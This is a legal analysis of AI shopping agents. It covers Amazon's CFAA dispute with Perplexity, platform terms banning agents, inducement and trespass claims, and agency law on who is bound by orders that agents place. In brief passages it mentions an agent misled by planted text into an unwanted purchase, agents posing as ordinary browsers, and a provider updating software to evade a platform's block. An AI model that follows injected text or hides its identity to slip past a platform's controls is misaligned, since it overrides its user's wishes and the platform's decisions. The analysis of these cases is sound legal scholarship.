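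The security evidence was limited too. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said that it had addressed the risks and that the expert had been unable to reproduce them fully. It had also argued that Amazon produced no evidence of damage to its reputation after the Assistant had operated for eight months, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*.

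Smith weighed these claims against Perplexity's large investment in the product, consumers' freedom to choose it, and the public interest in developing a new technology. Much of this weighing depended on the earlier conclusion that Perplexity had probably broken no law. But Smith accepted that the expert's statement gave some support to Amazon's security concerns, so stronger evidence at trial could change the balance.

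### When the browser moves to the provider's servers

In case 2, the user's local agent buys the toaster after the platform has told the provider to keep its agents out. Under Smith's ruling, it is the user who enters the platform's computers, through an account the platform has left open, so the provider does not need the permission the platform refused. A platform in the Ninth Circuit would therefore probably lose a CFAA claim against a provider whose agent worked like the Assistant, though the platform could still enforce its terms of service against the user.

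In case 3, the provider's servers contact the platform directly, so the fact that mattered most in Smith's analysis has changed. The ruling does not cover this case.

A platform would argue that the provider now enters with its own machines, as Power did. If a court agreed, the entry would be unauthorized under Power Ventures. Perplexity's fallback argument was that account holders had authorized the access themselves, but Smith didn't need to consider it. A cloud provider would need that argument, and would have to explain why Power Ventures does not already rule it out.

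The provider's better argument is that the user has only borrowed a computer. When someone uses a library computer to buy a toaster online, the customer, not the library, has entered the shop's website. A cloud browser can be seen as a similar borrowed computer, housed in a data center. The comparison is less convincing when the provider also supplies the agent's decisions, stores the sign-in and keeps the agent working while the user is away.

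One reason to treat cloud agents more cautiously is that a provider that keeps thousands of customers signed in on its own machines is an attractive target for thieves, whereas a local agent can use a session that stays on each customer's device. But this is a reason to regulate where providers keep credentials, and Smith did not rely on it. A local agent can also send private account data to the provider's servers in screenshots.

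The distinction also gives the most protection to local agents, which platforms find hardest to recognize, and less to cloud agents that openly sign their requests. A provider that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to run its browser on the user's computer, even if a cloud browser would be safer or easier to identify.

Smith tried to keep the ruling narrow. It applies to "access" under the CFAA, to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon, and to the technology as the parties described it in their filings. Smith did not decide how the law should treat more autonomous agents, whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, or whether Amazon's investigation costs count as loss under the CFAA.

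### Earlier disputes over who acted

Goldman compares the ruling with a copyright case about Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record television programs on the company's machines. The court in that case held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. This helps the provider in case 3, since it means a company can own the machine without performing the legally important act.

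The recorder in Cablevision copied the program the customer selected, while an AI agent asked for a good toaster has to interpret the request and choose among products the user may never have seen. The user's command therefore does much less to establish who acted. Copyright law and the CFAA also cover different acts, so Cablevision is a useful comparison rather than a rule.

Goldman's other comparison favors Amazon. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. The facts remain unclear, but as Goldman understands them, the brokers ran the software themselves and RMG continued to help, including by relaying their purchase requests. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman asks whether, under Smith's reasoning, Ticketmaster would now have to sue the brokers instead, or whether the RMG case suggests that Amazon should win against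 Perplexity on other grounds.

Because RMG relays requests, it is more like the provider in case 3 than the one in case 2. Goldman suggests that courts could reconcile the rulings by looking closely at what a software company does for its users and holding it responsible once it does enough. Nobody knows how much is enough, and Goldman expects inconsistent rulings and high defense costs as courts work that out.

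A company can also face a CFAA claim for getting someone else to enter. The airline Ryanair sued Booking.com in a Delaware federal court over outside companies' access to Ryanair's website. Those companies supplied Booking.com with Ryanair tickets. In July 2024, a jury found that Booking.com had induced a third party to access parts of the website without authorization. The trial judge set the verdict aside in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved the $5,000 loss that the Act requires.

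The verdict failed because Ryanair did not prove the required loss, not because the court rejected the idea that a company can be liable for access it arranges. But that idea may not help Amazon. Ryanair complained of unauthorized access by outside companies, whereas Perplexity's users have Amazon accounts and are allowed to use them. If a user's own access is lawful, the provider has not induced unlawful access.

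### Whose errand the agent is running

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, the lawyer Wu (2026) argues that courts should stop relying on where the software runs, because providers are moving agents onto their own servers. Wu would instead ask whose task the agent was carrying out. If it was the user's, a court should presume that the user's permission to enter the account also covers the provider. The platform could overcome that presumption by showing that the provider used a particular session for its own purposes.

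For example, an agent might open a user's order history to find out which toaster the user bought last time, as part of the task the user gave it. But if the provider has the agent copy the whole history to build a database of shopping habits, the provider is acting for its own purposes and can no longer rely on the user's permission.

Wu takes this line from agency law. A legal agent may do what the principal asked and whatever is necessary or incidental to it, and must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Wu traces the idea to Joel v. Morison, an 1834 English case that made an employer liable for what a servant does on the employer's errand but not for the servant's independent "frolic". Agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so the provider can exceed the user's authority but the software cannot.

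Kerr's test for borrowed passwords rests on the same principle. Wu's main addition is the presumption, which puts the burden on the platform and which Wu defends partly on grounds of fair notice. Without it, whether a purchase is a federal crime could depend on where the software runs and whether the platform has objected, and Wu argues that no party can see these facts at the moment of access. This argument is overstated for the provider, which knows where its own software runs and, in cases 2 and 3, has received the platform's objection. It is much stronger for the user, who may know neither fact.

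The errand test gives the same answer in cases 2 and 3. In both, the agent buys the toaster that the user wanted, so the provider inherits the user's permission wherever the browser runs. The fraudster with remote-control software does not inherit the retiree's permission, because the fraudster is plainly not running the retiree's errand. In case 4, buying a $400 coffee machine is neither the user's errand nor the provider's project, since planted text misled the agent. Wu's exception would not make the provider a hacker, which seems right, but the test does not determine who pays for the machine.

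Wu thinks Perplexity passes, because the trial court found that it received account data in order to carry out users' requests. Wu doesn't think Amazon's attempt to block the Assistant changes this, because Amazon blocked the software but left the customer's password valid. Wu calls such a block a "terms-of-service limit dressed in code". This description is harder to accept, because a technical block looks more like one of Van Buren's gates than a written term does, even when the platform aims it at software.

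A more serious difficulty is that the platform never sees the user's instruction. Amazon can see that someone opened an order history, but it can't tell whether the user asked for it. Wu replies that the platform's engineers can examine the provider's requests on its servers, and that the platform can obtain the rest through discovery, the exchange of evidence during a lawsuit.

This works for an agent that downloads thousands of pages it has no reason to open, but it works poorly when the provider misuses data from pages the task required. A screenshot of an order page leaves the same trace on Amazon's servers whether the provider deletes it afterward or uses it to train a model. The provider holds the instruction and the records of what it did with the data, so the platform would have to sue to get the evidence that justifies suing. A presumption would be easier to defend if providers had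 to keep those records.

Courts would also have to decide what counts as a provider's own ends. Wu draws the line at use that does more than serve the user's immediate command. Read strictly, this could treat a provider as a hacker for keeping screenshots to fix bugs. California courts have struggled with a similar issue under a state privacy law. Wu cites a 2021 decision that treated a vendor that recorded communications as an extension of its client because the vendor did not use the data for itself. Other courts have since adopted a "capability test", which asks what a vendor could do with the data. Few AI providers would pass this test, since almost any of them could reuse a screenshot.

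Wu's exception also sits in some tension with Van Buren, because it makes the provider's purpose decisive, whereas the police sergeant's improper purpose did not matter in that case. Wu can answer that the sergeant used his own credentials, while a provider has only the permission it inherits from the user, which never extended to the provider's own projects. That answer is reasonable, but it means that borrowed access follows a different rule from the one the Supreme Court applied to a person's own access.

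Wu's argument against giving platforms a veto is stronger than the details of the exception. Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature buys products from other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. If a platform's objection were enough to make a provider's entry unlawful, those retailers could use the same rule against Amazon.

### Back in the trial court

Later in August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported, and Smith's ruling stayed in place.

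On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court with a statement that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is only an allegation, but it challenges the factual basis of the ruling. Smith relied on the parties' descriptions of the system to decide who entered Amazon's computers, and expressly left room for a different answer on different facts.

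The previous evening, Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods and keeps whatever users share in secure storage. If Meta's servers use those stored credentials to contact Amazon directly, Muse will resemble the cloud agent in case 3 more than it does Comet. For now, Amazon is relying on its contract with shoppers. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted.

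## Platform terms, account suspension and trespass claims

Amazon could still enforce the Conditions of Use it cited to Muse users. The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its ruling left Amazon able to "regulate access to Amazon.com via private terms of service for its users" (quoted in Goldman's note beneath McCarthy's commentary). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) takes this to mean that Amazon may keep its restrictions but can't enforce them through the CFAA on these facts.

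The words "for its users" limit how much this helps Amazon, because a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Shoppers accept Amazon's terms when they open accounts, but the company that makes their AI agent may never have accepted them. A platform that relies on its terms therefore has a simpler claim against the customer, whom it would like to keep, than against the company it wants to stop.

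### Clauses on AI agents

The section on agents in Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) covers any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for someone. It applies to customers who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent". The agent must give its name in every request to Amazon's servers and answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer. It must not imitate human typing or solve CAPTCHAs, and it must stay away if Amazon has asked it to.

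An agent that meets these conditions may shop. The section does not forbid purchases or confine agents to the public parts of the store, although Cooley described Amazon's terms as confining them to those parts. The section was still in force in August 2026, according to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks platforms' terms. ConductAtlas listed the section as unique among 352 platforms.

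eBay starts from the opposite position. Its user agreement bans automated tools unless eBay gives permission, and the version that took effect in February 2026 names buy-for-me agents, bots driven by large language models and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*. An agent that put a toaster in the cart and left the decision to the user would allow for human review, but it would still be a bot driven by a language model. CX Network reports that eBay's instructions to bots also shut automated agents out of its shopping-cart pages, with an exception for Google's shopping bot.

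Pattison and colleagues list LinkedIn, WhatsApp and The New York Times among the platforms that restrict automated access generally. A plain "no bots" clause prohibits an AI agent's access whether or not the agent identifies itself.

Amazon's definition of an agent is broad enough to cover a browser extension that tries discount codes at checkout. Sellers were also unsure what counted as an agent when Amazon introduced a separate agent policy for them in March 2026. One asked on a forum whether a service that claims reimbursements from Amazon for sellers counted, and PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* found no official answer in the thread.

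### When the terms bind a shopper

Before enforcing online terms, US courts generally look for a notice that a reasonable person would see and an action that clearly shows agreement. Ticking a box next to a link to the terms is usually enough, but a link at the bottom of a page usually isn't unless the visitor knew about the terms. In Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms that the bookseller had only linked to on its pages.

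Amazon's Conditions of Use state that people agree to them by using its services. That statement alone would be weak evidence of agreement, but Amazon has also displayed notices at registration and checkout, and the Ninth Circuit enforced its terms on that basis in Wiseley v. Amazon (2017).

Later changes to a platform's terms are harder to enforce. Amazon reserves the right to change its Conditions at any time, but in a 2007 case about a telephone company, the Ninth Circuit held that customers don't have to keep checking a website for new terms. *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* (Morton, 2026) reported that eBay emailed its users a summary of its changes and gave existing users a month before the changes took effect. Someone who joined Amazon before it wrote the agent section could object to a lack of notice, but the objection weakens each time they place an order on a page that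 displays the Conditions. If an AI agent places the order, the person may never see that page.

A further problem in case 2 is that users may not know they are breaking Amazon's Conditions. Customers break them by using an agent that Amazon has asked to stay away, but Amazon may have sent that request only to the agent's provider. Ignorance is generally no defense to breach of contract, so these users could still be in breach. The pop-up that Amazon showed to Muse users removes this problem, at least for anyone who read it and then used Muse on Amazon again.

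### Damages and suspension

Contract damages aim to put the platform where it would have been if the user had kept the agreement. In case 2, the user might have bought the same toaster by hand, and the platform would have earned the same money from the sale. It may have lost a chance to show an advertisement or sell a more expensive model. Constantin reports that Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalization in its shopping pages. To recover damages for that, it would have to show with reasonable certainty what this shopper would otherwise have bought. A court might find a breach but award only a token sum.

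Some platforms set damages in advance in their terms. Since November 2024, X's terms have set them at $15,000 per million posts for large-scale automated access. Courts enforce such clauses if the figure is a reasonable estimate of the loss rather than a penalty. Amazon's Conditions contain no figure and require disputes to go to courts in King County, Washington, where a lawsuit over a single toaster purchase would cost far more than it could recover.

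Suspending an account is much easier than suing, because the platform doesn't have to prove a loss or go to court. Amazon's Conditions allow it to refuse service, cancel orders or terminate accounts "in its sole discretion". Losing an account can be worse for the user than paying damages, since it may hold gift cards and a media library. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, threatened to ban users who experimented with this sort of automation, according to Pattison and colleagues.

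Sources differ on what Amazon did to Comet's users. Schwarz writes in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* that Amazon "initially suspended customer accounts before reversing course", but gives no date, number of accounts or source. Wu writes that Amazon blocked the software but left customers' passwords valid. Both could be right if Amazon soon restored the accounts, but this evidence doesn't confirm the suspensions.

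Amazon's better-documented measures, the blocks on Comet and Muse, targeted the software rather than users' accounts. This makes commercial sense because customers can still buy from Amazon by hand when their agent is blocked, but have to shop elsewhere if their account is suspended. Suspension remains useful as a threat, especially when a platform can't reliably recognize and block a local agent.

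### Has the provider agreed to anything?

A provider may have accepted the platform's terms for its own purposes. LinkedIn eventually defeated hiQ on this ground, although the Ninth Circuit had thought hiQ probably did not violate the CFAA by copying public profiles. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, and in November 2022 Judge Edward Chen ruled that hiQ had broken it by scraping the site and by using contractors who set up fake accounts. Chen left some of hiQ's defenses for trial, including the argument that LinkedIn had known about the scraping and tolerated it.

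In December 2022, before trial, the companies agreed to a consent judgment, a court order on terms the parties have settled, under which hiQ owed $500,000 and had to stop scraping LinkedIn. That figure is a poor guide to what a court would award, because the companies negotiated it and hiQ had by then wound down its business. But the case shows that conduct can be lawful under the CFAA and still break a contract.

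Amazon may have a similar argument against Perplexity. In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity's 2024 promise to keep its agents out would last until the two companies agreed on terms. Amazon would generally need to show that it gave something in return to enforce that promise as a contract. The letter also mentions "Perplexity-managed Amazon accounts", and anyone who opens an account normally accepts the Conditions.

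Perplexity could answer that any such terms covered only its own accounts, not those of Comet's users. Meta v. Bright Data (2024) gives this some support. A California federal court found that Meta's terms did not prohibit scraping while logged off, even though the scraping company had held accounts. However, the result depended on Meta's wording, and Amazon's section also covers people who "enable" an agent.

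### Inducing the user to break the terms

A platform can also sue an agent's provider for causing a user to break their contract with the platform. Under California law, the platform has to prove that it had a valid contract with the user, that the provider knew about the contract and intended to cause a breach, that the user broke it as a result, and that the platform suffered harm. Knowing that a breach is substantially certain to follow can count as intent.

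In case 2, the platform's letter helps establish what the provider knew. If the provider keeps supplying an agent that presents itself as an ordinary Chrome browser, it should expect users to break a rule requiring agents to identify themselves. The provider could reply that its product works on thousands of websites and that users choose where to send it. That reply is less convincing if the provider releases an update to get around one platform's block.

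The closest precedent concerns Glider, a program sold by MDY that played the computer game World of Warcraft on customers' own computers while they were away. The game's developer, Blizzard, prohibited bots and built software to detect them, and MDY changed Glider to avoid detection. A trial judge found MDY liable for interfering with Blizzard's contracts with its players. In 2010, the Ninth Circuit vacated that finding because Arizona law required the interference to be improper and the facts on that point were in dispute.

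Like Comet, Glider ran on the user's machine, so the case suggests that a provider can face this claim even if it never accesses the platform itself. But Blizzard had clearer evidence of harm. Bots annoyed other players, and Blizzard said it spent $940,000 a year responding to complaints about them. An AI agent that buys something for a user doesn't make the shop worse for other customers.

A provider in California has another defense. In Ixchel v. Biogen (2020), the state's supreme court held that interfering with a contract that a party may end at will supports a claim only if the defendant's conduct was wrongful apart from the interference itself. The provider could argue that this rule covers Amazon's contracts with shoppers, who can leave at any time and whose accounts Amazon can close. Amazon would answer that Ixchel involved a company that lawfully ended its contract, whereas Comet's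 users keep their accounts and break Amazon's rules.

Constantin describes Amazon's amended complaint against Perplexity as relying on contract law rather than hacking law. If Amazon pursues a claim for inducing breach, it will have to prove that its customers broke their agreements, even if it never seeks money from them.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and courts have applied it to servers. A platform can bring the claim without having a contract with the agent's provider, but it must show harm.

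Bidder's Edge collected listings from several auction websites so that people could search them together. Its software generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic, as Pattison and colleagues note, and the company kept collecting listings after eBay objected. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), a federal judge in California granted eBay an injunction. The traffic had not crashed eBay's systems, but the judge reasoned that if the court allowed it, other companies might do the same and their combined traffic could slow or disable the site.

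Three years later, in Intel v. Hamidi, California's supreme court took a stricter view of what counts as harm. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, had sent emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff on six occasions. Intel objected that its employees lost time reading and discussing the messages. The court ruled 4–3 for Hamidi because the emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's computers. It did not reject the eBay ruling, explaining that in such cases the defendant's traffic had impaired the computers or threatened to.

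An AI agent that opens a few dozen pages to buy a toaster is much closer to Hamidi. The platform would have a stronger claim if it added up the traffic from all of a provider's users, especially if agents load many more pages than people do. But some of that traffic replaces browsing that customers would have done anyway, and a large shop's servers are built for heavy use. The platform would need measurements of slower service or lost capacity. Chesney accepted Amazon's investigation costs as loss under the CFAA, but under Hamidi, staff time spent responding to an intrusion is not harm to the machines.

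### How much weight a refusal deserves

Goldman is uneasy about both possible answers. If websites can turn their preferences into contractual barriers, ordinary people may incur serious liability by visiting a site without checking whether they have permission. But Amazon made it very clear that it did not want Perplexity's agent in its store, and Goldman asks why the law should not support that refusal. Platforms need some such power to resist attacks, though Goldman expects them to claim more than they need.

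Retailers are likely to put up more barriers to automated agents. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who’s Really at the Keyboard*, advise them to prohibit such agents explicitly, obtain conspicuous consent and keep records of any attempts to get around their blocks. Conspicuous consent would answer some objections about notice, but it would do little for a shopper who has to accept similar terms at every large store.

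Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it thinks should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has a fair point about a business's freedom to choose its partners, but a delivery app brings the restaurant an order through a new intermediary, while Comet's user is already an Amazon customer, signed in to an account that Amazon provided.

A refusal's weight should depend partly on who received it. A message shown to the user during the purchase deserves more weight than a clause in terms the user accepted years ago, or a letter sent only to the provider. The sanction matters too, because blocking the agent enforces the platform's choice with little harm to the user, whereas closing the account also takes away things that have nothing to do with AI agents. Amazon's Conditions don't distinguish between these kinds of notice or sanction.

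### Cases 2 and 3

The table assumes that the platform's terms are like Amazon's, that they bind the user and that the provider has not accepted them.

| Action | User | Provider in case 2 (local agent) | Provider in case 3 (cloud agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit for breach of terms | Probably in breach, but damages are likely to be small | Not liable | Not liable |
| Suspension | Platform can close the account | Loses access to that customer's account | Loses access to that customer's account |
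| Suit for inducing breach | Does not apply | Possible after the letter, but harm is hard to prove | Possible after the letter, but harm is hard to prove |
| Trespass to chattels | Weak without harm to the servers | Weak without harm, and the provider can deny that it touched the servers | Weak without harm, though the provider's machines contact the servers directly |

Moving the browser to the provider's servers could change the result under the CFAA, but it makes little difference to a contract claim. If anything, it slightly weakens the user's position. Amazon requires customers to keep their passwords confidential and restrict access to their accounts, so a user who gives a cloud agent the password may break a second rule. A local agent can work in a session the user has already opened.

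Smith's ruling therefore protects the provider in case 2 more than it protects the user. The provider built the agent, received the platform's letter and decided whether the software would identify itself, yet the platform's most direct remedies are against the user. Schwarz thinks pursuing users may be more legally appropriate, because Amazon addressed its agent terms to them. That reading of the contract is sound, but pursuing users puts the risk on the party least likely to know that the platform has refused.

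## What the user authorized: agency law and contracts made by software

A shop may accept an AI agent's order even though the user never wanted it placed. Agency law, which determines when one person's act binds another, covers such disputes. It starts from what the principal, here the user, asked for, and the platform's rules on AI agents matter little.

US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, in which judges, lawyers and professors summarize the case law. Section 1.01, printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines agency as a relationship in which the principal and the legal agent both agree that the legal agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

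### How far an instruction reaches

A legal agent has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants, judging by the principal's words and conduct (section 2.01). Few instructions cover every detail, so section 2.02 adds acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. The boss set no price limit and stressed the urgency, so the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service.

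If a human assistant received the toaster instruction, paying a normal delivery charge would be incidental to the purchase, but signing the user up for a yearly membership to get free delivery would not. The user said to buy only if one model was clearly the best, so if two look equally good, the assistant has to leave one in the cart without buying it. If the assistant reasonably but wrongly thinks one stands out, the purchase is still within actual authority, because a principal who gives a legal agent discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it.

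Under agency law, an agent sometimes has to ask what an instruction means. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, discusses training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often. But questions take the user's time, and an AI agent that asked about every purchase would save little work.

### What the seller can rely on

The seller usually hasn't heard the instruction, so agency law also protects sellers who reasonably rely on appearances. Under section 2.03, a legal agent has apparent authority if the seller reasonably believes that the principal authorized the agent, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did, not only to the agent's own assurances.

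In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the law professor DeMott describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's company sent a representative to hire singers for recitals that promoted its records. The company had told the representative to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue, but the representative hired singers on ordinary, unconditional terms. The company had to honor those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual limit.

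In 2006, by contrast, a court rejected a railroad's claim against a business called Recovery Express. A man using a Recovery Express email address had bought scrap railcars from the railroad with a check for about $115,000, which bounced. Recovery Express had given him the address, but the court held that an email address alone doesn't suggest authority to buy railcars. Otherwise, a night watchman with a company email address could make the same contracts as the president.

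A signed-in shopping account is closer to the position Edison's company gave its representative. The account is for placing orders, and the shop can't see that the user set a $100 limit. The size of the order still matters, because a shop that receives an order for 100 coffee machines from a private home has reason to ask whether it is a mistake.

Apparent authority is harder to apply when an AI agent presents itself as an ordinary browser, because a shop that thinks the customer is clicking has no belief about anyone else's authority. Section 2.05 may still help the shop. It makes a person liable for intentionally or carelessly leading a seller to believe that a transaction is on that person's account, if the seller justifiably relies on that belief to its detriment, for example by shipping the goods. A court would then have to decide whether it is careless to use an AI agent whose maker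 warns that outsiders can trick it.

### Approving an order or calling it off

A principal can approve an unauthorized act afterward, which lawyers call ratification. Under section 4.01, conduct that reasonably suggests consent can count as ratification, such as using goods that a legal agent had no authority to buy. Section 4.06 protects principals who did not know the material facts. Principals must also accept or reject the whole transaction, so they can't keep the goods and refuse to pay for them.

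A principal can revoke actual authority at any time, even after promising not to, but the revocation takes effect only when the legal agent has notice of it (section 3.10). Apparent authority can last longer, because it ends only when the seller can no longer reasonably believe that the legal agent has permission (section 3.11). If a user tells an AI agent to stop but leaves it signed in, a shop may have a good argument for enforcing an order that arrives a minute later.

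These rules don't give a platform a general power to revoke the user's delegation. In cases 2 and 3, where the platform has forbidden AI agents, the provider may have trouble getting into the account, but if the shop accepts the toaster order, the user can't use the platform's ban to get out of the purchase. The ban can still matter indirectly, because under section 3.09 actual authority ends when the legal agent should conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer agree. A user who learned that they could lose their account by buying a toaster this way might well call it off.

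### Loyalty and helpers

A legal agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit (section 8.01) and must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's business (section 8.02). Suppose a toaster maker pays an assistant a commission, and the assistant picks that maker's $95 model over an equally good one for $60. The purchase is within the user's limits but breaches the duty of loyalty. The user can consent to such an arrangement, but only if the assistant has disclosed all material facts and the consent covers this purchase or purchases of this type (section 8.06). A vague sentence about "partners" in an app's terms would probably not meet these conditions.

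Section 8.05 prohibits legal agents from using the principal's confidential information for their own purposes. Kolt mentions that AI agents could use what they learn about a user for marketing or for training new models. Wu's errand test relies on the same distinction between the user's purposes and the provider's.

Legal agents must also pass on facts the principal would want to know (section 8.11). In case 2, the platform has told only the provider that it forbids AI agents. If the provider were the user's legal agent, it would probably have to tell the user about the letter before risking the user's account.

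A legal agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does (section 3.15). AI agents already divide tasks among further AI agents, and Kolt asks whether they should also be able to hire human workers. Hiring a person would raise the familiar question of whether the user permitted it, but starting another program may not raise a question of subagency, because the Restatement does not recognize programs as legal agents.

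### Why a program is an instrument

Only a person can be a principal or a legal agent. "Person" here includes companies, governments and other bodies that can have legal rights and obligations, but not programs, which can have neither. DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter, or lead drafter, compares an "electronic agent" to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, because it is an instrument of the person who uses it.

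This rule makes the user responsible for the program's failures. DeMott explains that this includes malfunctions that neither the user nor the designer expected. The user also can't call the malfunction a "frolic", which is an employee's departure from work for personal purposes, because a program has no personal purposes.

The rule works well for companies that install and test their own software. Desai and Riedl recount how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 after its chatbot offered a customer a price the airline did not want to honor. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website and could check its answers much more easily than passengers could. A shopper using an AI agent has much less control, because the provider chooses the model, can change it overnight and decides when it must ask for confirmation.

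### The AI agent as the user's tool

Desai and Riedl are the main recent defenders of treating AI agents as tools. They argue that software can't consent to a relationship and that penalties can't deter it the way they deter a person. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as making AI agents stay within their authority and disclose whom they represent.

On the tool view, if the AI agent places an order, the user has placed it. Sellers don't have to ask what private instructions the user gave the agent, and users can't keep the good purchases and disown the bad ones. Desai and Riedl think fears of runaway spending are exaggerated, because an AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller cooperates. They expect the limits in sellers' programming interfaces to prevent many errors.

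That answer doesn't work as well for an AI agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary pages. The seller cooperates in that its checkout accepts the order, but it may not know that software is placing it. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs when the user wanted one. Under DeMott's rule, the order is still the user's. To escape it, the user would have to rely on the law of mistake, perhaps by arguing that the seller should have noticed something odd.

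### The provider as the user's legal agent

Stern and Greenwood agree that software can't be a legal agent, but they argue that the company operating it might be, since a company can consent, own property and pay compensation. As the user's legal agent, the company would owe the user loyalty and care. The software would be the company's instrument, so its malfunctions would be attributed to the company.

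This best fits agency law's requirement of a person who can bear duties, but the provider must also agree to act for the user. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* surveyed the consumer terms of four products and found that they placed most of the risk on users through disclaimers and liability caps. It found that Anthropic's consumer terms neither expressly promised fiduciary duties nor expressly denied an agency relationship. OpenAI's separate agreement for businesses expressly denies an agency relationship.

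Such a clause isn't decisive, because under section 1.02 courts look at the relationship and not just its label. A provider that invites people to delegate their shopping and then carries out their instructions appears to have agreed to act for them. But the law firm ZwillGen thinks AI developers currently have no inherent fiduciary relationship with end users. It says fiduciary duties fall on businesses, such as wealth managers, that use AI to serve their clients.

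It can also be hard to identify the right provider. *AI Agents are not ready* lists the companies that may shape a single agent's behavior, including the model's developer, the company running the model, the app maker and the suppliers of the agent's tools. The user may have a contract with only one of them and can't inspect most of what controls the agent. Making the app maker answerable for its suppliers would be simpler for the user, but the app maker may have little control over a model it rents.

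Legislation could impose the duties without a court having to find an agency relationship. *Designing Loyalty*, an August 2026 brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, recommends a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer AI agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. That duty would help more with the commission on the $95 toaster than with the 100 mugs, since buying too many is incompetent but not disloyal.

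### The AI agent as if it were a legal agent

Kolt applies agency law's ideas more directly to the AI agent itself. Kolt thinks we can no longer assume, as earlier writers could, that a program just follows its programming, because some systems now interpret open-ended instructions and can deceive people. Rules on discretion, honesty and loyalty are useful for judging how such a system behaves, even if it isn't a person.

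An older commentary in Communications of the ACM goes further and argues for giving sufficiently sophisticated programs the status of legal agents, partly to protect their users. A legal agent's unauthorized act doesn't automatically bind the principal. An unauthorized order for 100 mugs would bind the user only if the program reasonably appeared to the seller to have authority or the user later approved the order.

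A human who claims authority they don't have can owe the seller compensation under section 6.10. An AI agent has no money, so the seller would lose that protection unless the law made the provider or an insurer pay instead. Kolt acknowledges that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people can't interpret. Comparing an AI agent to a human legal agent therefore helps describe what it should do, but doesn't settle who should pay when it fails.

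### What the electronic-transaction statutes add

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) treats software as a tool. It dates from 1999, and the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that can start an action or respond to a message without a person's review. An AI shopping agent and a shop's automatic checkout both easily fit this definition.

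Section 14 allows two electronic agents to make a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. California Civil Code *Section 1633.14* (2023) has the same rule. A user therefore can't cancel the toaster order just because no human clicked the final button. The drafters thought the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments include acts by the person's electronic agent. Their example is a computer that orders new stock when supplies run low. But under section 9, the effect of the order depends on the circumstances and on other law. According to the comments, a person can also contest a signed record by proving fraud, forgery or another ground for invalidating it.

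The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar provision. A contract doesn't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. Congress left attribution, the hardest part, to other law.

Section 10 lets individuals undo some errors. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 and the shop's software offers no chance to correct it. The shopper can cancel by promptly reporting the error and following reasonable instructions for returning the goods, as long as the shopper hasn't used or benefited from the goods. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record* contains this rule.

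Section 10 is narrower than the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests when it presents the section as an important protection for people who use AI agents. The section covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but the 100 mugs were an error by the user's own software. According to the drafters' comments, ordinary rules on mistake govern errors by an electronic agent, unless the parties agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error. If a shop had agreed to check orders against the user's spending limit and hadn't done so, the user would have a much better case.

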